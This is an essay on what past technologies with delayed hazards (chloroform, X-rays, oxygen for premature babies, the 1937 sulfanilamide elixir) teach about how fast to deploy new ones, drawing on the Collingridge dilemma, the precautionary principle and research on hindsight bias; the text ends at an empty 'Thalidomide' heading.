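# What past technologies with late-appearing hazards teach about how fast to deploy a new one

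## Why the speed of deployment is hard to judge

Deployment means putting a technology into use outside the test setting, as when a drug moves from the trial ward to the pharmacy or a fuel additive from the laboratory to the filling station. Some technologies, such as X-rays, asbestos and leaded petrol, came into wide use before anyone understood their worst hazards. Others spread quickly and did a great deal of good. Still others were held back, and some people died waiting for them. Researchers in public health, law and the history of technology have long studied these cases, and participants in the current dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) also draw on their work. The practical question is how fast a new technology should be allowed to spread when it works and people want it, but nobody knows what it will do to them over thirty years.

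The speed of deployment is hard to judge partly because a technology's benefits and harms tend to reach different people at different times. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the benefits of an innovation as usually expected, concrete, immediate and private, and its harms as usually unexpected, diffuse, delayed and shared. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a study of fourteen hazards, finds that the costs of preventing harm are tangible and fall soon on parties who can see them coming, whereas the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and usually come later. Both patterns favour going ahead, but regulators can also have reason to delay, because they will hear from the victims of a harmful drug they license and seldom from the people a delayed good drug would have saved.

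### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the standard version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what those effects are or will be, and they must still be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at once. Early on, the design is easy to alter, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify altering it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

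Collingridge's own example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not foresee air pollution or lead in petrol. Today anyone can list the car's bad effects, but changing it takes decades because other technologies have come to rely on it and would have to change too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. It is more commonly called *lock-in*, the state in which a technology has become too embedded to remove cheaply or quickly. For example, a family with gas heating, a gas cooker and a gas fire pays far more to give up gas than a family still choosing its first stove.

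Genus and Stirling complain that Collingridge's dilemma is better known than his proposals for dealing with it. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes are found quickly and cheaply, do little damage while they last, and cost little to fix. In practice, that means keeping several technical options open and choosing many small units over a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure.

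Croy objects that Collingridge's advice to keep technologies easy to correct requires knowledge that Collingridge says nobody has. Making a technology easier to correct costs money, and how much to spend depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have judged how much to spend on monitoring it. When the need is urgent, as in Croy's example of the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course may be more reasonable. Croy responds to the problem of missing knowledge by arguing that ignorance is never quite so complete. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car, and most new technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

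The record of the last half-century supports Croy to a fair extent. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators have mostly caught up, though late, with technologies that do harm by a familiar route, such as known pollutants from combustion. Regulation was slow and bitterly contested when the route was new, as with photochemical smog, which a scientist in Los Angeles traced to car emissions in the 1950s. The article also points to civil aviation, where engineers cannot fully calculate the risk but have built in layers of backup, and where a small number of competent organisations share what they learn. Fatal accidents there have declined for decades. The Collingridge dilemma is therefore a tendency that is stronger in some fields than in others. In AI policy, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) links the dilemma to the "pacing problem", the inability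 of legal institutions to keep up with technical change, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses that Collingridge never thought it insurmountable.

### Late harm and the two ways of being wrong

*Latency* is the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of the harm. A sunbather's burn appears by evening, but skin cancer may not appear for decades. *Exposure* is how many people or places a technology reaches, and how strongly. If a technology spreads fast and its harm takes decades to show, a great deal of harm is already on its way when the first cases appear, and stopping at once doesn't help the people already exposed. The European Environment Agency speaks of "pipelines" of unstoppable consequences. The faster the technology spreads and the longer the latency, the more harm is already on its way.

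An *early warning* is the first credible report that a technology may cause harm, before there is proof, like a burning smell from a wall socket. People who receive one can err in either direction. A *false negative* is a real hazard that people treated as safe, as when a householder blames the smell on the neighbours' cooking and the wall catches fire. A *false positive* is a restriction imposed against a hazard that later proves not to exist, as when a school sends everyone home over a suspected gas leak and then finds that the smell came from food. Restricting something useful also carries a *cost of delay*, the harm done by withholding it. For example, a driver who waits a year for a safer car spends that year driving one with weak brakes.

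The *precautionary principle* is the rule that serious possible harm can justify action before there is proof. A parent follows it by taking an unlabelled bottle away from a toddler without first analysing the contents. The best-known official text is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures. The German policy-makers who developed the principle in the 1970s likewise required the cost of prevention to be in proportion to the likely benefit. Critics often attack a much stronger version, which forbids introducing anything until its makers have proved it harmless.

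The European Environment Agency cites the response to a London cholera outbreak in 1854 as an early use of the precautionary principle. Cholera killed about 500 people in one parish in ten days. The physician John Snow found that nearly all of the 83 people who had died in the area by 5 September had drunk from the Broad Street pump. On 7 September he recommended disabling the pump, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. Snow had no proof and little support. The Royal College of Physicians had called his theory of waterborne cholera untenable, and Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the responsible organism until 1884. But Snow understood that disabling the pump would only annoy some Londoners if he was wrong, while leaving it in use would cause more deaths if he was right.

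The 1854 cholera outbreak around London's Broad Street pump was an easy case. Cholera symptoms can appear within hours, cleaner piped water was available nearby, and no industry depended on the pump. The outbreak was already declining when officials removed the pump handle. Asbestos is harder because disease appears decades after exposure, and acting on a warning threatens jobs and products that people value.

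Three methods help reveal hazards earlier or limit the damage before they are known. A *controlled trial* compares people given a treatment with similar people not given it, ideally assigned at random. *Staged deployment* widens use in steps, each allowed only after evidence from the step before. *Surveillance after release* is the systematic collection of reports of harm once a product is in use, as when a carmaker logs every complaint of a sticking accelerator. Latency limits all three methods. For example, a two-year trial cannot reveal a harm that takes twenty years to appear.

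### A bad outcome and a bad decision

People often confuse whether a past technology did great harm with whether the decision to deploy it was reasonable, given what people knew at the time or could easily have found out. The standard has to include what they could have found out, since otherwise the surest defence would be never to investigate. Someone who buys a used car without doing a ten-minute brake test is not excused by not knowing that the brakes were bad.

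Negligence law has had to make this separation precise. Courts ask what the defendant should have known when acting, and judges often use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand: failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of the injury *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*. By this formula, skipping an inexpensive test for a large possible harm can be negligent even when the harm is improbable. But *P* must be the probability before the accident, and the people estimating it usually know that the accident happened.

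Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how much knowing the outcome affects people's judgment. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour tape about a city with a new drawbridge. An operator on duty through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. Students who heard the case as a planning hearing mostly thought the flood too unlikely, and only 24% would have hired the operator. Of those who heard almost identical evidence as a trial after a flood, 56.9% said the city should have hired one. The sample was small, and the students judged alone rather than deliberating as a jury would. The gap also doesn't show which group was wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may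 also underrate disasters that have not happened yet, which is at least as worrying for a new technology.

Once people know how something turned out, they overrate how predictable it was, an effect called *hindsight bias*. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff gave students short accounts of little-known events, including a colonial war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account, while others also read an ending, true or invented. Both groups then estimated how probable each possible ending had been. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an ending as more probable when they had been told it happened, by about 11 percentage points on average. Students told to answer as if they did not know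 the ending still overestimated what they would have foreseen.

Fischhoff also found that the students' view of which facts had mattered depended on the ending they were told. Those told of a British victory gave great weight to a remark that the officers had learned caution from their defeats, and those told of a Gurkha victory gave it much less. Similarly, a warning in an old factory report may stand out to a modern reader because the reader knows it came true, and passes over the warnings beside it that came to nothing.

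Attempts to replicate the classic 1975 study of hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists three attempts, with a success in 2021 with 890 people and failures in 2024 and 2025. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports the bias in a wide range of laboratory and real-world settings, from medical diagnosis to patent evaluation.

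*Outcome bias* is a related error that persists even when people know the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey told 20 students about a physician who chose a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the choice higher if the patient lived than if he died, although they knew the risk was 8% in both cases. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and also found that the outcome affected ratings of the decision. Baron and Hershey add that when nobody can see what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, and stronger evidence if the decision maker has a motive to hide what he knew.

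Warning people about hindsight does little to correct it. In the drawbridge experiment, a judge's caution barely changed the verdicts (56.0% with it, 57.7% without). *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* suggests that reconstructing the earlier point of view might help. For a technology, that means choosing a date, listing the evidence available by that date, asking what a modest further test would have shown, and only then passing judgement.

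### Questions to put to each case

The European Environment Agency tried to judge its fourteen hazards by what it called "the spirit of the times". In 2001 it set its authors four questions: when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do, what costs and benefits followed and for whom, and what lessons remain. With some adaptation, they become five questions about pace:

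- How large was the benefit, and who would have gone without it during a delay?
- When did the first credible warning appear?
- How long was the latency?
- Could anyone undo the deployment, and at what price?
- Who held the evidence?

The Agency's questions cover the benefit and the date of the warning. The questions about latency and reversibility come from the dilemma. Much faster deployment is justified for a product whose harm shows within a week and which shops can withdraw in a day than for one whose harm appears slowly and which is built into the walls of houses. The last question separates what society knew from what one company or ministry knew, because a decision can be reasonable for a buyer but indefensible for a seller who knew more.

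A study of disasters alone cannot show how often fast deployment goes wrong. Every hazard in the Agency's study was a false negative. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless restrictions to include as well, but found none suitable. Most contributors had also played an active part in the histories they told. Baron and Hershey remark in passing that nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well, and much the same is true of technologies. Suppose that ten fast deployments in a century ended in disaster. If there were twenty fast deployments in all, half went badly; if there were a thousand, one in a hundred did. Readers of a book about the ten disasters could not tell which was the case. Asbestos and leaded petrol should therefore be studied alongside vaccination campaigns run at speed, and alarms that led scientists to stop work over dangers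 that did not materialise. Even a mixed collection would not give a failure rate for fast deployment if its cases were chosen by hand.

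## Early medicine: chloroform, X-rays and oxygen for premature babies

Doctors adopted chloroform, X-rays and extra oxygen for premature babies before any law required them to test such treatments first. All three were clearly useful and spread within a few years, but their harms came to light differently. Chloroform killed some patients within minutes. X-rays burned the skin within weeks but caused cancer only after years or decades. Oxygen blinded some babies in the months after birth, when much else in their care was changing, so only a comparison between groups of babies could identify it as the cause.

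### Chloroform

Until the 1840s surgeons operated on conscious patients while assistants held them down. In October 1846 a Boston dentist demonstrated that a patient who breathed ether vapour felt little pain, and in November 1847 the Edinburgh obstetrician James Young Simpson announced that chloroform had the same effect. Chloroform smelled better than ether, worked faster and needed no apparatus beyond a handkerchief. According to *Anæsthetics in Hospital Practice*, an 1860 article, doctors also thought it harmless and believed they had found the perfect anaesthetic. They had little basis for this, as Robert Glover, an English physician, had tried chloroform on animals in 1842 and placed it in a new class of poisons.

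Hannah Greener, aged fifteen, died near Newcastle on 28 January 1848, less than three months after Simpson's announcement. She was having a toenail removed and was very frightened of the chloroform. According to *Anesthesia*, a summary of such deaths from 1852, about two drachms (a teaspoon and a half) made her unconscious in half a minute, and she died within about two minutes. Snow's *On the Administration of Chloroform* (1851) lists further deaths in Cincinnati by February 1848, in Boulogne by May, then in Lyons, Berlin and, by February 1850, Mauritius. Most of the patients were being treated for something minor, such as a bad tooth or an abscess.

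John Snow, known for the Broad Street pump, was also a leading expert on anaesthetics. He read *On the inhalation of chloroform and ether* to a London medical society twenty days before Greener died. In *The fatal chloroform case at Newcastle*, a letter to the *Lancet* four weeks after her death, he recalled the paper's warning that chloroform inhaled from a handkerchief continues to accumulate in the body.

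Snow then worked out how the strength of chloroform vapour affected the way animals died, as *The Cause and Prevention of Death from Chloroform* (1852) reports. Animals that breathed air containing 3 to 5% chloroform vapour took ten to fifteen minutes to die. Their hearts kept beating for about a minute after their breathing stopped, and sometimes a few gasps in that time revived them. At 8% or more they died very suddenly, and breathing and heartbeat stopped together. With ether the heart always outlasted natural breathing, because air with 50% ether vapour was no more powerful than air with 5% chloroform. Someone giving ether therefore had a warning sign and some time to act, which someone giving strong chloroform might not have. Since a handkerchief could deliver almost any strength, Snow wanted doctors to use an inhaler that diluted the vapour.

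Snow also thought the list of deaths proved that handkerchiefs were to blame. Eight of the first eleven deaths involved a handkerchief or napkin, and in the two that involved an inhaler, no doctor was giving the drug. But Snow did not know how many people had inhaled chloroform safely by each method. If nearly everyone used handkerchiefs, nearly all the deaths would involve them, even if they were no more dangerous than inhalers. His animal experiments are better evidence. Other doctors blamed some peculiarity of the patient. That explanation seems unlikely, because eleven of the first fifty or so people known to have died had inhaled chloroform before and survived.

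Physiologists argued for another sixty years over whether chloroform killed by stopping the breathing or the heart. The answer determined whether the person giving the drug should watch the chest or the pulse. In 1864 a committee of London's Royal Medical and Chirurgical Society concluded that chloroform weakens the heart. Edward Lawrie, a British surgeon in Hyderabad, disagreed, and the Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, paid for commissions to investigate. According to *The Hyderabad Commission on the Action of Chloroform* (1889), one commission experimented on 141 dogs and concluded that chloroform could not kill while breathing continued. The London physician Lauder Brunton joined a second commission in India believing that chloroform killed by stopping the heart, but the experiments led him to agree with Lawrie, according to *Some Points in the Ether-Chloroform Controversy*. Other physiologists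 kept finding that chloroform depressed the heart.

The commissions were wrong, probably in part because they relied on dogs. Benjamin Ward Richardson, a physician who used chloroform to put dogs down painlessly, wrote in *Chloroform Fatalities* (1895) that in at least 5,000 cases he had never seen a dog die accidentally, though people sometimes did. He suspected that fear explained the difference. In 1911 Goodman Levy, a London physician, showed in cats that *light* chloroform anaesthesia combined with adrenaline, which the body releases when frightened, could make the heart quiver instead of pumping. This combination would explain why healthy, nervous people died at the start of small operations, and it may have killed Hannah Greener. It also means dilute vapour was less safe than Snow believed. More experiments on deeply anaesthetised dogs would not have helped much, because the fatal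 combination seldom arose in them.

Each chloroform death was sudden and obvious, yet doctors couldn't tell from experience how dangerous the drug was. Suppose chloroform killed one patient in 2,000 and ether one in 5,000. A doctor who gave chloroform 1,000 times would have a 61% chance of seeing no deaths, and one who gave ether 1,000 times would have an 82% chance. John Erichsen, senior surgeon at University College Hospital in London, said in *Abstract of a Clinical Lecture on Death from Chloroform* (1872) that he had seen one death from chloroform in twenty-five years. Supporters of chloroform quoted a single death in 36,500 uses at the Edinburgh Infirmary and none in 25,000 during the Crimean War, but Williams reported in *The Relative Safety of Ether and Chloroform* (1893) that he had looked for the data behind these figures and found none.

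Reliable numbers came from pooling records, an early form of surveillance after release. German surgeons began collecting returns in 1891. *German Statistics Regarding Anæsthetics* reports that by 1897 they had 327,593 cases, with a death rate of 1 in 2,039 for chloroform and about 1 in 5,000 for ether. *Ether v. Chloroform* (1902) reports that at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London between 1875 and 1890, chloroform killed 13 of 19,526 patients and ether killed 4 of 21,332, or about 67 and 19 deaths per 100,000. Some of the difference may reflect who received which drug, since patients were not assigned at random and many hospitals reserved chloroform for infants and the old. But Jacob, in *The Chloroform Death-Bill for Twelve Months* (1881), found that most of the year's 25 recorded deaths came in very simple operations, so frailty probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

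Pain relief justified adopting *some* anaesthetic quickly. Few people facing an amputation in 1848 would have refused an anaesthetic with a one in 2,000 risk of death. But ether was already available, so chloroform's extra deaths have to be weighed against its advantage over ether, which was mostly convenience. In the first months, a doctor could reasonably choose chloroform. By April 1850, in *More Deaths from Chloroform*, the Boston surgeon John Collins Warren could count at least eighteen published deaths and report that his colleagues used ether daily without harm. Warren was not impartial, since he had performed the famous ether operation of 1846, but a hospital could have checked his claims by keeping a register. After Warren's paper, it is hard to defend using chloroform for minor operations such as removing a toenail or a tooth.

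Switching was also cheap, because a hospital only had to buy a different anaesthetic. London's large hospitals had mostly switched to ether by 1876, nearly thirty years after Greener's death, but the change did not last everywhere. St Bartholomew's gave chloroform about 1,200 times a year before 1890 and about 2,300 times a year in the decade after, although its own records suggested that ether was safer.

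### X-rays

Wilhelm Röntgen, a German physicist, discovered X-rays in November 1895, and doctors immediately saw the value of examining a broken bone without cutting. Injuries soon followed. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) reports that within three months a man had given himself a bald patch by trying to photograph a coin through his head, and a month later the inventor Thomas Edison complained of sore eyes. Another experimenter exposed his abdomen for two hours a day and developed pain and diarrhoea. His symptoms cleared up after a fortnight in the country, returned when he went back to work, and stopped when he used a lead shield. Because the harm was quick and reversible, these changes in effect tested whether X-rays were the cause.

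Even so, experts argued about the cause of the burns until about 1900. Some blamed static electricity, others ozone or platinum particles from the tube. Experiments on rats then showed that the rays themselves did the damage. Meanwhile some doctors worried more about the public's fear than about the burns. In *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis* (1898), the Denver physician G. H. Stover complained that newspaper stories about burned patients were seriously hampering surgeons.

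William Rollins, a Boston dentist, recognized early that X-rays were dangerous. *Radiation*, Lambert's chapter in the European Environment Agency's study, describes how Rollins tested an X-ray tube's shielding by placing a photographic plate outside it. If the plate did not fog in seven minutes, the shielding was good enough. Between 1900 and 1904 he published more than 200 papers urging doctors to use the smallest possible exposure, but many ignored him. Edison's assistant Clarence Dally lost an arm to radiation injuries and died in 1904.

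But operators learned to protect themselves. *Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) estimated their risk by comparing the names in a memorial book of people who died of radiation with the membership lists of radiological societies. Those who began X-ray work in 1896 had roughly a 13% chance of eventually dying from it in Germany and 24% in the United States, though these two figures are speculative. The risk was 1 to 2% for those who began between 1900 and 1908, and nearly zero by 1935. Most of the fall came within about five years, before any official rules existed. The book could include only deaths that someone had connected with radiation, so the estimates for later years are probably too low.

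Cancer took much longer to appear. Among the victims who died of skin cancer, half had chronic skin damage within 6 years of starting work, half had cancer or had lost a finger within 17, and half were dead within 31. In 1911 a German physician named Hesse estimated the delay before cancer at only about nine years, but X-rays were then fifteen years old, so he could not have seen a case with a delay of twenty years. With any young technology, the harms seen first are those that develop quickly, so their average delay underestimates the true latency.

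Professional bodies issued radiation protection rules from 1913 onwards, and in 1928 an international congress in Stockholm adopted common recommendations. Scientists based them on visible harm. In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed limiting workers' monthly dose to a hundredth of the dose that reddens skin. By Lambert's rough conversion, that allowed about 700 millisieverts a year, compared with today's limit of 20. According to Doll, experts generally thought from 1928 until 1945 that anyone who avoided visible tissue damage would also avoid cancer.

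They had some evidence to the contrary. In 1927 the American geneticist Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies roughly in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a safe dose. In 1931 the pathologist Harrison Martland, who had studied women poisoned by radium while painting luminous dials, suggested that even minute amounts of radioactive material might cause some cancers. But most experts did not yet accept that cancer begins with a mutation.

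Leukaemia was harder still to connect with X-rays, because it leaves no scar where the rays entered and also occurs in people who were never exposed to them. Doctors reported suspicious cases from 1911, but a major review in 1934 left open whether to count it as a radiation injury. In 1944 a researcher named March matched a list of American radiologists with published death notices and found that leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of their deaths from known causes, against 0.44% for other physicians. Doctors had watched patients for fifty years without settling the question, and March's comparison required only a membership list and back issues of three journals.

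X-ray burns led to protection because operators felt them within weeks, knew the cause and could move the tube or put up a sheet of lead. Cancer appeared decades after the exposure, when operators could not tell what had caused it and it was too late to prevent. Protection against burns also reduced cancer, since smaller doses cause less of both. The remaining danger fell on people whose doses never burned them and who therefore had no warning.

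Many of those people gained nothing from the exposure. According to Lambert, nearly every shoe shop in the 1940s and 1950s had an X-ray machine that kept children amused by showing them the bones of their feet while their parents chose shoes. Some machines delivered about one roentgen a minute, so one minute of use gave a child's feet roughly the weekly limit that experts had set for X-ray workers in 1934. Beauty parlours used X-rays to remove unwanted hair, and doctors used them to treat ringworm in children, many of whom later developed cancer.

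Doctors also X-rayed pregnant women to measure the pelvis. Rollins had warned against the practice in the early 1900s, though not because of cancer. In 1958 the epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked it to childhood leukaemia, and many doctors refused to believe her until others repeated the finding. Doll later estimated that these examinations had caused about 5% of childhood cancers, or some 75 cases a year in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States.

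It was reasonable for hospitals to adopt X-rays quickly, because the benefit was large and a patient with a bullet in the leg could not wait thirty years for the cancer figures. But it was unreasonable to neglect shielding, which cost little, when people knew about burns within a year. Shops should not have used X-ray machines to fit shoes. Nobody in 1940 knew the size of the cancer risk, but the benefit was almost nil, so even a small risk was not worth taking.

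### Oxygen for premature babies

Premature babies often turn blue because their lungs cannot supply enough oxygen, and extra oxygen turns them pink again. In the early 1940s researchers in Detroit found that air with 70% oxygen, instead of the usual 21%, almost eliminated the irregular breathing common in these babies. One of the researchers, Wilson, cautioned against unrestricted use, according to Cochrane Neonatal's *VON Grand Rounds* (2025), but other doctors and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended giving oxygen liberally. Closed incubators that held the oxygen in went on sale in the late 1940s. Some hospitals kept babies in more than 70% oxygen for weeks. As late as 1953 a leading textbook stated that concentrations above 60% appeared to do no harm.

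In 1942 the Boston eye doctor Theodore Terry described premature babies with a greyish membrane behind the lens of the eye. He called the condition retrolental fibroplasia, now known as retinopathy of prematurity. By 1953 it had blinded about 10,000 children, some 7,000 of them born in the United States. William Silverman, a New York paediatrician who treated some of the children, acknowledges in his history *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, online at Neonatology on the Web, that the figure is an educated guess. Reedy, in *The discovery of retrolental fibroplasia and the role of oxygen*, notes that the disease was concentrated in the most advanced American nurseries. These nurseries saved more of the smallest babies and also gave them the most oxygen.

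Experiments on kittens later showed how the damage happens. A premature baby's retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, has not finished growing its blood vessels. High oxygen makes the young vessels close, which happened within hours in kittens. Afterwards, new vessels grow wildly, bleed and leave scars that can pull the retina loose.

The cause of the disease was still unclear in 1950. Researchers proposed more than 50, including vitamins, iron, light and too little oxygen. A survey at a Boston hospital found that the disease had risen with the use of oxygen, iron and a vitamin preparation, but less closely with oxygen than with the other two. In Baltimore, two ophthalmologists gave vitamin E to alternate babies. None of the 11 treated babies developed the disease, compared with 5 of the 15 untreated babies. Senior colleagues found this so convincing that they persuaded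 the pair to stop the trial and treat every baby. Nine other groups then failed to confirm the effect.

Silverman and his colleagues had a similar experience with ACTH, a hormone they hoped would check the growth of blood vessels. They gave it to 31 babies with early signs of the disease, and 25 went home with normal eyes. At another hospital, 6 of 7 untreated babies went blind. ACTH looked like a cure, but two untreated babies had recovered, so the doctors ran trials at both hospitals, drawing blue and white marbles from a box to decide which babies received the hormone. About a third of the treated babies went blind in at least one eye, against a fifth of the untreated, and more of the treated babies died. About three-quarters of early cases turned out to clear up without treatment, nearly the success rate the doctors had credited to the drug. Without these trials, hospitals might have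 given a harmful hormone to thousands of babies.

Suspicion of oxygen also began with a comparison. In 1951 Kate Campbell, a paediatrician in Melbourne, reported an idea colleagues had brought back from overseas, that the disease was common in America, where nurseries used oxygen freely, and rare in England, where they used it sparingly. A small trial at Gallinger Hospital in Washington then suggested a link between oxygen and the disease. When specialists met in early 1953 to plan a larger study, a minority thought the evidence against oxygen was already strong enough to make another trial immoral. Others feared that cutting oxygen would kill babies or damage their brains. The Gallinger doctors, who knew the defects of their own trial, wanted the larger one.

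The resulting National Cooperative Study ran in 18 American hospitals from July 1953 to June 1954. It enrolled babies of 1.5 kg or less who had survived their first 48 hours. Hospitals telegraphed the coordinating centre about each baby and received its treatment assignment by return telegram. Babies assigned to "routine" oxygen got concentrations above 50% for 28 days. Those assigned to "curtailed" oxygen got it only when their condition demanded it, and never above 50%.

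The planners wanted to expose as few babies as possible to whichever policy was worse. They expected blindness in 10 to 20% of the routine group and 2% of the curtailed group, and calculated that they needed 50 babies in the routine group to tell these rates apart. They raised this to 68 to allow for deaths and lost contact. On the advice of the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, they put one baby in the routine group for every two in the curtailed group. Staff checked deaths weekly. After three months they saw no clear difference in survival, so every new baby in the other nine months received curtailed oxygen.

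Of the 53 babies on routine oxygen whose eyes doctors could follow, 12 (23%) had scarring, compared with 35 of 533 (7%) on curtailed oxygen. Most of those 533 entered after random assignment had ended, but the difference is large and fits the kitten experiments. Among babies enrolled during the randomised part, 15 of 68 (22%) on routine oxygen died, as did 36 of 144 (25%) on curtailed oxygen. The organisers announced the main result in September 1954, and the epidemic soon ended.

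The trial took one year and gave unrestricted oxygen to 68 babies, who would probably have received it anyway. By then, twelve years had passed since Terry's description. If a group of nurseries had run such a trial when they first began giving oxygen liberally, it could have exposed the danger before thousands of children lost their sight. Testing Treatments' *A tragic epidemic of blindness in babies* concludes more broadly that doctors should evaluate every medical innovation in a planned way before general use.

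### Cutting the oxygen too far

The Cooperative Study's evidence on survival was much weaker than its evidence on blindness. It left out 634 babies of the same weight who died in their first 48 hours, when most deaths from prematurity occur, so it could not show whether restricting oxygen in those two days was safe. It was also too small to rule out a modest rise in deaths. An earlier trial at Bellevue Hospital in New York was too small as well. In that trial, 12 of 40 babies on low oxygen died, compared with 9 of 45 on high oxygen, and the doctors attributed the difference to chance. Later reviewers calculated that a trial of that size had only a one in eight chance of detecting a 50% increase in deaths, and that a reliable one would have needed 626 babies.

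Nurseries nevertheless adopted a simple limit of 40% oxygen. New York City's health department had recommended it in April 1954, five months before the national results. Its advisory committee had approved the limit with an exception for babies struggling to breathe, but the version sent to hospitals omitted the exception. The limit also matched the evidence poorly, because in the Cooperative Study the risk of scarring rose with the number of days on oxygen and did not depend on the concentration. Even the study's curtailed group could receive up to 50% when a doctor judged it necessary.

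Deaths probably rose as a result. Neonatology on the Web reports that at Johns Hopkins Hospital, 8% of premature babies died in their first six days in 1944 to 1948, when doctors gave oxygen freely, and about 12% in 1954 to 1958, when they restricted it. In 1962 the British researcher Alison McDonald reported that, among children born before 31 weeks of pregnancy, those who had received oxygen for longer were more often blind but less often had spastic diplegia, a form of cerebral palsy that mainly affects the legs. In the same years doctors became able to measure the oxygen in a small sample of blood, and they found that many babies with lung disease had far too little in their blood while breathing 40% oxygen. By the mid-1960s doctors were giving more again.

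In 1973 the British researcher Cross estimated how many babies had died because oxygen was restricted. In England and Wales, blindness from the disease had fallen by around 50 cases a year, while deaths on the day of birth had run more than 700 a year above what he expected. By this reckoning, some 16 babies may have died for each one whose sight was saved. The estimate rests on trends over time, and newborns were also dying from other causes in those years, including influenza and two antibacterial drugs that doctors gave them. *NeOProM*, the protocol for a later set of trials, repeats the ratio and adds that more than 150,000 premature babies died of respiratory failure in twenty years of restriction, but many of them would have died under any policy. The hospital records, McDonald's findings and the blood measurements all suggest that restricting oxygen killed some babies, though none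 confirms the figure of 16.

The mistake lasted about a decade, partly because its victims were hard to recognise. A premature baby who died for want of oxygen looked like any other premature baby who died, so no parent could trace the death to the 40% rule, and a doctor who followed the rule had little to fear from a court. The parents of a blind child, however, could ask what had happened and sue. Day (1980), in *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, reports an award of $2.88 million to a 27-year-old man who had gone blind as a baby in the Cooperative Study.

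Doctors returned to the question with much larger trials once a skin sensor could track oxygen continuously. The sensor estimates *saturation*, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin carrying oxygen. NeOProM, published in 2018, pooled five trials with 4,965 babies born before 28 weeks and compared a target of 85 to 89% with one of 91 to 95%. Fewer babies on the lower target needed treatment for eye disease, but their risk of death was 17% higher, with a plausible range of 4 to 31%, and they more often developed a dangerous bowel disease, according to the 2024 review *Strategies for the prevention of bronchopulmonary dysplasia*.

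The trials' main measure combined death with major disability. The two groups did not clearly differ on that measure, so the combined figure alone does not show the difference in deaths. The choice between the targets depends on how much eye disease people will accept to prevent a death. Doctors can now treat most of that eye disease, and most people would favour the higher target. The choice may matter less where few such babies die. Willgerodt, Bührer and colleagues (2023), in *Similar adverse outcome rates with high or low oxygen saturation targets*, found about the same rate of bad outcomes with either target in an area of low mortality. According to *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care*, doctors still do not know the best range for premature babies.

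## Thalidomide and the rule that drugs must be tested before sale

The American doctors who ran the 1953 oxygen trial chose to do so, but US law has increasingly required drug makers to test new medicines. Since 1938 they have had to show that a drug is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. Congress passed each law after a medicine had killed or maimed people. Since the 1962 law passed, critics have argued that it causes more deaths than it prevents.

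### The elixir of 1937

Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, cured streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. Its laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell. No law required a test for toxicity, and the company sent out 633 shipments without one (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

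Patients, many of them children with sore throats, died of kidney failure after one to three weeks of illness. The first shipments left in early September, and by 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, were reporting deaths. AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* puts the total at 105. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the drug, and they recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could legally seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Had the company called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* credits the recall with saving as many as 4,000 lives. About six gallons killed 105 people, so at the same rate the other 234 could have killed around 4,000 if patients had drunk them all.

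Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have confirmed it, although the firm's owner said that nobody could have foreseen the deaths. The tests were cheap and the possible harm was enormous, so skipping them was negligent even by the standards of 1937. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made such tests compulsory. Before selling a new drug, a company now had to send the FDA evidence that it was safe, though not that it worked. The company could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected within sixty days, a period the agency could extend.

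### Thalidomide

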